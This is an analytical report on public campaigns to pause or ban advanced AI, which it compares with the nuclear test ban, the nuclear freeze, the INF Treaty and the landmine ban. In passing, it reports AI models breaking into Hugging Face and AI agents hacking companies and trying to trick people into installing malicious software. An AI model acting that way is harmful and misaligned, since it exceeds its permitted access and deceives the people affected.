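In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for the letter. The companies ignored it, as Gizmodo notes, and OpenAI later released GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Two months later, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, so signing it did not require a chief executive to change anything at their company.

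In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to permit. Its website gives examples, such as letting AI decide on nuclear launches, but the organisers endorse no specific list. This leaves negotiators plenty of room to bargain, which is desirable under Putnam's theory, but foreign ministries have no text to accept or refuse.

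The call is open only to people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", so it is not a mass petition. Its signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua University, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Experts are among the few people in China whom campaigners can hope to influence.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Altman and Amodei did not sign, although Gizmodo reports that the launch materials quoted both of them on the dangers.

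Employees of the leading AI companies published the fifth text, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option to pause later.

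| Text | Date | Signatures | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 31,810 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Hundreds at launch | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
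| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | 71,390 on its own site in July 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,324 by early August | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing down |

Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement and the employees' letter, neither of which would have stopped Anthropic from training its next model, but he did not sign the one that could have. Executives' signatures are therefore good evidence that they take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that they would accept a particular limit.

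### Public buy-in as a condition for lifting a ban

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, governments should not lift the prohibition before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Buy-in here means public consent to building superintelligence. For an international agreement, deep public buy-in means almost the reverse, which is public support for the limits.

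Requiring public consent to lift a prohibition is different from having public support to adopt and defend one, and the difference is greatest when people are indifferent. An indifferent public would keep an existing prohibition in place, because it would not have consented to lifting it. But it would do very little to make a government adopt the prohibition, or to defend it against companies that wanted it gone.

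The Statement also leaves open which public must consent and who would measure that consent. Americans might be ready to lift the ban while Indians were not, and a company with a promising cancer drug could try to persuade both publics. Signatories may also disagree about what they have signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures, but a signatory who never wants superintelligence might not accept those as enough.

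### Two totals for one petition

The Future of Life Institute gives two very different signature counts for the Statement. Its list of letters showed 134,015 in both February and June 2026, but the Statement's own site showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from the same petition run by Ekō, an online campaign group. The higher count is older, so newer signatures can't explain the difference.

The layout of the list makes clear that 134,015 refers to the Statement, but the institute doesn't explain what the figure includes. It may include signatures that people never confirmed by email, since the institute says it filters and reviews the ones it publishes. Or it may include more signatures from partner petitions. In plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum user guessed that Ekō's signatures get less checking and count towards the total. Neither explanation is confirmed, so 71,390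 is the safer figure.

By that count, growth nearly stopped after the launch. The Statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. It then gained only about 6,000 in nearly nine months. Most people probably signed because they had seen the launch in the news. Signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to paying a subscription or attending a meeting, so even the higher total would be weak evidence of how well organised the supporters are.

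### The marches and the 3.5 per cent threshold

The main organizer of street protests is PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 that wants to pause development of the most advanced AI. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that could replace humans and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

PauseAI's London protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 attended the one in February 2026 at its peak, and that the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI had joined forces with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. The marchers were worried about jobs, art and democracy as well as extinction, and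 they ended the day by discussing their fears in small groups.

In November PauseAI's British branch brought hundreds of people back to the streets of London, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported, though that figure is too vague to show whether the crowd had grown since February. Campaigners also marched for a treaty in several cities on 14 November. But the summer's incidents clearly hadn't produced a mass movement. In San Francisco on 17 September, only dozens marched past OpenAI and Anthropic to demand a global treaty and a local state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. About 43,000 people were in the city that week for Dreamforce, a technology conference.

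Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later noticed that none of these campaigns had failed after 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at their peak. In the United Kingdom, which has about 69 million people, that share is 2.4 million, or roughly 8,000 times the February crowd.

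But all of these campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. A government facing such a campaign needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to obey orders. When millions of people are in the streets, many of those soldiers and officials have friends and relatives in the crowd, and some stop obeying. A campaign for a treaty needs officials, both at home and abroad, to do something new. If 2.4 million people marched in London, Chinese soldiers and civil servants would have no more reason to disobey Beijing than before.

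Even for campaigns against governments, the 3.5 per cent threshold is only a pattern in past cases. Chenoweth warned in 2020 that it was not a law, and named Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011 to 2014 as exceptions. Many campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. A movement that can bring out 3.5 per cent of a country's population usually has much wider support already, so the size of the crowd may reflect the movement's strength more than it creates it.

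Nobody has found a similar turnout threshold for treaties. Some international rules, such as the Security Council's 2001 order against terrorist financing, needed no marches, while the anti-nuclear movements brought out hundreds of thousands of people. A march of a few hundred can still get a campaign into the news and train its organisers, but it doesn't make politicians fear losing their seats.

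### What the campaigns obtained

The clearest success is the employees' letter, which senior executives signed even though their companies had ignored a much larger petition in 2023. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* takes the signatures as proof that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow. The employees asked for less than the 2023 petitioners did, since supporting the development of tools requires almost nothing of a company. They are also hard for the companies to replace, and their letter followed OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face. We can't tell from one case which of these factors mattered most.

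Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive, implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected new guardrails within days.

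Legislators have paid attention too. In October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk whose witnesses included current and recently departed AI company employees (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot", citing AI agents that had hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. National politicians have mostly responded to a different grievance, anger about data centres.

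The summer's events were only part of the cause. California enacted a law on AI companies' safety practices in autumn 2025. Before its issue on the OpenAI incident, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter had reported on an Illinois safety bill and companies' comments on a pause. In June, Anthropic argued that the world lacked the means to slow AI development deliberately, and the employees made almost the same point in July. The Hugging Face break-in probably sped up a discussion that insiders had already begun.

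Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the employees' letter, according to the technology site The Decoder. The pause letter may also have made it easier to discuss a slowdown three years later, although this is hard to test. On the evidence so far, most of the pressure came from the incidents and the employees, with campaigners supplying demands and practical help.

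The campaigns have not obtained a pause, a prohibition or a treaty. The Red Lines deadline is the end of 2026, and governments have not agreed on a list. Companies can withdraw the promises they have made, and a company that keeps its promise may fall behind one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the reason no lab feels able to slow down alone. This competition also makes the companies' change of mind matter for a treaty, because executives who would accept a limit if it applied to everyone have a reason to want governments to impose one.

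### Whether the alarm is manufactured

Some critics think the public alarm is artificial. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, republished a commentary by Leslie Eastman, who thought the San Francisco marchers' custom T-shirts and careful message suggested the movement was not grassroots. A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a related complaint, accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

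T-shirts are cheap, and an organiser with a large budget for hiring marchers would presumably have hired more than a few dozen. Criticism of the movement's campaign funding is fairer. The Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and Transformer has disclosed that the institute also donates to its publisher. A movement that depends on a few donors can stop abruptly when they lose interest. But the institute's money doesn't explain why majorities favour caution in surveys by pollsters with no connection to it.

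A more serious charge is that the alarm serves AI companies. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end civilisation is also advertising it, and strict rules may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. Quartz made a version of this argument when it read an essay in which Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as partly a way of positioning Anthropic. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock-market listing shortly before Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June.

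Amodei replied in the June essay that public concern was justified and that being open about real risks was part of democratic accountability. A company can profit from a true warning. Hugging Face, a separate firm, detected the break-in there and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. Many people who warn of extinction also have no AI company to promote, and the Statement on Superintelligence would forbid what several companies say they are trying to build.

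The employees' letter is harder to dismiss as advertising because many signatories hid their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026), records 267 anonymous signatures among the 1,134 from the first day. Signing anonymously does nothing for someone's reputation and suggests that some employees feared repercussions. Even so, a treaty that let today's leading companies write the licensing conditions could protect their market whether or not the danger was real, so independent scientists and governments would need to set those conditions.

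### Allies with more members

Unions and churches already have dues, branches and regular meetings, which PauseAI lacks. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has nearly 15 million members. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The declaration calls for independent safety standards and for keeping AI companies from gaining undue influence over the rules that govern them.

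When a union's leaders endorse a cause, its members may still be far from striking or voting differently. Unions also have divided interests. Office workers may fear that AI will replace them, while electricians and builders earn good wages from data centres. A union could win job protections in a contract and then have little reason to keep campaigning for an international treaty.

Churches have fewer of these conflicts and a much wider reach. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter on Church teaching, to AI, and representatives of the Future of Life Institute have visited him. Evangelical leaders including Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The Catholic Church has members in nearly every country, including many African and Latin American countries with few AI campaigners. That would help a proposal in the General Assembly,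 but it would have much less influence in China, where the state tightly controls religious organisations.

Parents' groups can point to identifiable victims, which Keck and Sikkink found helpful in campaigns across borders. California has required chatbot makers to take precautions against suicide and remind children that they aren't talking to a person. These victories are valuable, but each protects children in one state and does not restrict the training of more powerful systems. Parents might join a campaign for a treaty if its rules on dangerous AI also covered the chatbots their children use.

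Of the campaigners' allies, opponents of data centres showed the most electoral strength, in the local votes of November 2026. They could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer in the United States, and some of the San Francisco marchers shared their worries about energy. But a company can often satisfy a town by paying for its own power plant. To turn this opposition into support for a treaty, campaigners would have to persuade people who don't want a data centre nearby to oppose unregulated ones abroad too.

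## The campaigns against nuclear testing and the nuclear arms race

Opponents of nuclear weapons twice built the kind of mass movement that AI campaigners lack, and a treaty followed each time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came after years of protest against radioactive fallout, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came after even larger protests against new missiles. Protest helped to start negotiations in both cases, but the Cuban Missile Crisis may have done more to get the first treaty signed, as may Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the deployment of the missiles for the second.

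### Fallout and the pressure to stop testing

In March 1954, Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, caused what the Nuclear Museum calls the worst radiological disaster in US history. Fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Winds carried fallout from such tests around the world, including to countries that had no nuclear weapons.

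Scientists gave the campaign against testing much of its evidence. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries. Later that year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in growing teeth and bones, because the body treats it like calcium. The first results, published in 1961, showed rising levels in children born in the early 1950s. Scientists disagreed about the harm from such small amounts, but parents now knew that strontium-90 from the tests was in their children's bodies.

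The main American campaign group was SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957. The US diplomat Akalovsky recalls in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories, that the 1958 demonstrations were big in England and smaller in the United States. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought an estimated 50,000 women out to protest in about 60 American cities.

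President Eisenhower was open to arms control but favored other measures, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that protest at home and abroad led his administration to prioritize a test ban. According to ZNetwork, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the political losses from further tests would exceed the "slight military gains". In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began negotiations. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt first, so Eisenhower was also responding to a rival that appeared more peaceful.

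### Why only a partial ban passed

The negotiators could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests. From far away, a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would be spies. American opponents of a ban also claimed the Soviets could weaken a test's seismic signal 300-fold by carrying it out in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, calls this claim exaggerated.

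The two sides haggled over the number of inspections for years. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three and the United States 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, after resuming testing. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections and the Soviets said they might accept two or three. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed. The two governments also disagreed about when to discuss verification, which Moscow wanted to leave until after they had agreed on a treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

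Atmospheric tests are much harder to hide than underground ones because aircraft can collect their radioactive debris outside the country that carried them out. Leaving out underground tests therefore removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The United States had already suggested banning atmospheric tests first in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961. The Soviet Union rejected both proposals.

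The Soviets most likely changed their minds because of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The crisis gave the talks new impetus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, also helped. In November 1962 he offered to speak to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on Kennedy's behalf. Kennedy accepted, and Cousins carried messages between them over the following months, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023). Cousins had this access partly because he led a movement, but he used it for quiet diplomacy.

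Kennedy announced new talks in a speech on 10 June 1963. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October, four months after Kennedy's speech. By then, the public had waited more than nine years since the Castle Bravo test. More than 120 states eventually joined, but France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

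The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was the public's complaint, but it did far less about the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the number of tests went up, as the sociologist Meyer points out in *How to Save the World*. Disarmament groups shrank. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists several reasons, including exhaustion, the Vietnam War and a widespread belief that the nuclear crisis was over. Mass protests returned only a generation later, prompted by a new fear of war.

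### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a "freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could form an opinion on it without understanding missile technology. That November, three state senate districts in western Massachusetts voted on the proposal. The historian Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan for president also voted for the freeze. Reagan then began a large arms build-up, and members of his administration spoke of fighting and winning a nuclear war. This frightened many more people into supporting the freeze.

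| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 88% of 180 meetings backed a freeze |
| March 1982 | Newsweek poll | 60% in favour; 43% unaware of the campaign |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly one million people |
| November 1982 | Ballots in nine states | Passed in eight, including California by 52% to 48%; failed in Arizona |
| 13 December 1982 | UN General Assembly | Two resolutions for a freeze passed by wide margins |
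| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed a non-binding resolution, 278 to 149 |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate | Rejected a freeze, 58 to 40 |
| November 1984 | Presidential election | Reagan won 49 of 50 states |

The campaign was popular and well organised. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed a freeze, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. The General Assembly votes showed support at UN scale within three years of Forsberg's proposal. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) counts these votes among the campaign's victories, but they were recommendations, and the superpowers kept building weapons.

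Congress gave the campaign little more. The House resolution let the two governments decide when and how to freeze their arsenals. Maar notes that a week after the resolution passed, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Politicians could vote for both measures and please supporters of the freeze as well as supporters of the missile.

### Why Reagan won anyway

Many voters supported the freeze but did not choose candidates based on it. In November 1982 Californians passed the freeze measure and also elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate. In an April 1982 memo, the White House aide Red Cavaney warned that the freeze could dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". Jobs did matter in the 1984 election. The economy was growing strongly by then, and Reagan's opponent, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control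 a defining issue, although the freeze was part of the Democratic platform.

Low salience was only part of the explanation. Reagan also gave worried voters less reason to oppose him. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes a special group that the White House created in 1982 to counter the freeze campaign. White House aide James Cicconi recommended using the campaign's language to win over some of its supporters. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield that he said would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him eight months earlier as a reply to the freeze. By 1984 Reagan was giving speeches about compromise with the Soviet Union.

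Maar, who studied these memos at the Reagan Library, concludes that the campaign's own success weakened it. According to Meyer, anti-nuclear movements generally shrink once governments seem able to manage the danger, even if they haven't removed it. The Soviet Union also hurt the campaign in September 1983, when one of its fighters shot down a Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow harder to argue for.

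The White House clearly thought it could lose votes over the freeze. An anonymous memo from December 1982 warned of losses among Catholics, whose bishops were preparing a letter against the arms race, and recommended stressing Reagan's opposition to abortion instead. Opponents can beat a popular policy this way without changing voters' minds about it, if another issue matters more to those voters.

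### The missile protests in Western Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe unless talks removed the need for them. The Soviet Union had already deployed the SS-20, a missile that could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. Many Europeans feared that the superpowers would fight a nuclear war on their territory. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981 and about 550,000 in The Hague in October 1983. The textbook chapter *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* notes that women often led the protests. In 1981 activists set up a peace camp at Greenham Common, a British base for the cruise missiles.

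The protesters failed to keep the missiles out, and deployment began in late 1983, but they had influenced the US negotiating position. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to an article in History News Network, the State Department official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from her movement's banners, which demanded no cruise missiles, no Pershings and no SS-20s. The West German government had also lobbied for a zero option, partly to calm the protests.

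Burt made his remark as a joke over a drink, and the administration adopted the slogan largely to weaken the people who had written it. Most observers thought the Soviet Union was bound to refuse Reagan's offer. But because the offer was public, it would be awkward to withdraw if the Soviet Union later accepted.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did agree, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles under unusually intrusive inspections. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, put these missiles at only 3 to 4 per cent of the existing nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads.

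### What produced the INF Treaty

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movements much of the credit for nuclear restraint. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, he credited public pressure with the testing halt of 1958, Kennedy's treaty and the Reagan administration's support for the zero option. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, he also stresses the freeze's wide appeal to churches, unions and professional bodies. Evidence from inside governments, such as Dulles's warning and the White House memos, supports his view that protest worried people in power. It is much weaker evidence of why two leaders signed a treaty in 1987, when the protests had mostly ended.

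Knopf makes a narrower claim that fits the dates better, which is that the freeze campaign made Reagan's officials start negotiating sooner. They had wanted to finish a round of weapons modernisation first. In Knopf's account, protest can put arms control on the agenda, and campaigners can later help a president win ratification, but they have little influence on the details negotiated in between. The zero option is a partial exception, since a protest slogan became the core of a treaty. A statistical analysis in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms talks during the Cold War.

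Supporters of the deployment think NATO won the treaty by ignoring the protesters, because Moscow would have had no reason to give up its own missiles if the protests had stopped the new ones. The best evidence comes from Gorbachev, who called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" in a private meeting in October 1986. The missile could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes. Gorbachev may have stressed the threat to persuade his colleagues to make concessions, but he repeated the point in his memoirs.

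The missiles alone do not explain the treaty either, because they had been in place since 1983 and Gorbachev's predecessors had not agreed to eliminate such missiles on both sides. Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons and overruled his defence ministry. He thought the arms race was ruinous for the Soviet economy. Scrapping a few per cent of the arsenal would save little, so the larger savings would have to come from better relations with the West. Reagan hated nuclear weapons, according to several historians, and needed a success after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales.

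Public opinion still helped at the end, when America's allies were the most likely to block the deal. Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Helmut Kohl in West Germany both had misgivings about removing the missiles. Thatcher accepted their removal in May 1987, shortly before an election, mainly because she would not break with Washington. Kohl gave up 72 older Pershing missiles under pressure from abroad and from overwhelmingly anti-nuclear opinion at home. In Putnam's terms, the public had made it politically damaging for these governments to reject the deal.

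Protest affected arms control, but the decisive bargain took place between leaders. A University of Notre Dame essay (December 2025) overstates the case when it says that progress on nuclear limits has usually resulted from protest and advocacy. Experts had also worked out much of the theory of arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* traces the shared idea to a community of American specialists, whose models shaped what leaders thought possible.

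The treaty also outlasted most of the support for it. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and withdrew in August 2019. Gassert and colleagues describe a short outcry, after which few Europeans seemed worried. An agreement can survive for three decades without a mobilised public, but there may then be nobody left to defend it when a government decides to withdraw.

### The Soviet side and the scientists' back channels

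The Soviet government faced no free mass movement. Some citizens demonstrated despite the danger, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, challenged official nuclear policy. But nobody could organise a Soviet equivalent of the New York rally or put a freeze on the ballot. Protest therefore put much more pressure on Western governments than on the Soviet government, which worried even some people who wanted an agreement.

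Scientists could sometimes reach Soviet leaders when protesters couldn't. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together researchers from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons, and doctors later formed a similar network. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that these contacts mattered to Soviet policy, contrary to the common belief that their influence was negligible. Few outsiders can reach the leader of a centralised state, but a leader they convince can act without winning a vote.

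The clearest example involved the inspection problem that had limited the 1963 treaty, when Khrushchev's government feared that foreign experts would be spies. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests. His adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, then agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up earthquake sensors around both countries' test sites. Although Reagan had declined to join the moratorium, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986 to work beside the main Soviet test site.

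Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in these contacts, say that the Soviet openness had a dramatic effect in the House. In August 1986 the House voted to restrict American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Better verification removed the old technical objection, but political objections remained, and the treaty has still not entered into force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

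Soviet scientists probably helped bring about the INF Treaty too. They advised their government not to copy SDI and to rely on cheaper countermeasures. By early 1987 Gorbachev's experts had convinced him that SDI would not work for the foreseeable future, so he could sign a separate deal on missiles without first making Reagan give up the program. The scientists' influence depended heavily on who was in charge. Pugwash had existed for nearly 30 years before a Soviet leader gave its ideas this much weight.

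### How far the comparison with AI goes

Support for limits on AI today resembles support for a nuclear freeze in March 1982, when 60 per cent wanted one and many had never heard of the campaign. Even after the freeze campaign built the kind of organisation that AI campaigners still lack, voters put the economy first. AI campaigners should therefore expect politicians to endorse a slowdown in principle while funding the AI race. They should also expect a rival proposal that makes the danger sound solvable, as the Strategic Defense Initiative did. This could be a promise that better AI will defend us against dangerous AI.

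With the test ban, governments removed fallout, a personal and visible grievance, without stopping the arms race. A treaty that covered only harmful chatbots could likewise satisfy many worried parents while the AI race went on.

Verification methods from nuclear testing are harder to apply to AI. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, so training an AI system is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one. A partial agreement might start with what outsiders can check, such as the number and location of chips. American and Chinese researchers could test verification methods together before their governments agreed to use them, as the seismologists did in Kazakhstan, though they would still need both governments' permission.

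Other differences make an AI agreement harder. Governments owned the bombs and could order a stop to testing, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and lobby against rules that would cost them money. Hydrogen-bomb tests also did nothing to improve people's daily lives, while many people expect AI to speed up medical research. The superpowers had roughly comparable arsenals by the 1980s, so a mutual halt would not obviously have favoured either side, whereas a halt in AI might.

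A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the freeze movement's influence at 20 to 40 per cent for Reagan's change of course and only 5 to 15 per cent for the treaties that followed. These are personal estimates, but the gap between them matches Knopf's finding that protest does more to start talks than to settle them. The contributor also thought that a pause on AI had few allies among the political elite. The employees' letter of July 2026 has since added some allies within the companies. The freeze had the support of far more elected politicians than a pause on AI has, but it still lost in the Senate.

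## The landmine ban and the nuclear weapons ban treaty

The campaign against landmines never drew mass street protests as the nuclear freeze campaign did, yet 122 countries signed a ban 14 months after Canada invited them to. Campaigners and a group of willing governments wrote the treaty without waiting for the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. Campaigners against nuclear weapons later used the same method to get a treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

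### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). According to the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the founders had seen what mines did to the communities where they worked and concluded that only a complete ban would solve the problem.

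Governments first took up landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. A review that ended in May 1996 produced tighter rules, such as a ban on mines that metal detectors can't find, but several military powers wanted to keep landmines. The failure of the Geneva talks frustrated many governments, the Red Cross and campaigners, according to Mines Action Canada, a campaign group.

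Canada then held a conference of its own in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. It had 50 participating countries and 24 observers, according to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. Some, like Angola and Bosnia, had serious mine problems. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every country to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. This astonished most diplomats, because they usually settle the outcome of such meetings in advance. Government representatives at the conference strongly criticised the announcement, according to *The Ottawa Process*, an essay on the lessons for campaigners.

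The preparations still went quickly. That December the General Assembly voted 156 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to agree on a ban. According to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, Austria drafted a text, and experts met to discuss it in Vienna in February 1997 and to discuss verification in Bonn in April. In June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of a complete ban. Only governments that supported this declaration could take full part in the final negotiations, which kept out those that wanted to weaken the text.

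The negotiators met in Oslo in September under rules that let them adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, the Americans gave up, and 89 states adopted the text on 18 September. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they cannot exempt themselves from any rule. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any countries, and entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than six and a half years after the ICBL's founding.

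The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, which may have brought in some of the signatories. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that campaigners who had been meeting junior diplomats were suddenly meeting ministers and heads of state. Support rose from 89 states in September to 122 in December, but the prize can't explain the whole increase. A brochure by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) suggests that more than 100 governments already supported a binding ban before the Oslo talks. According to the Acronym Institute, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, told the signing ceremony that a handful of signatures had once seemed an achievement.

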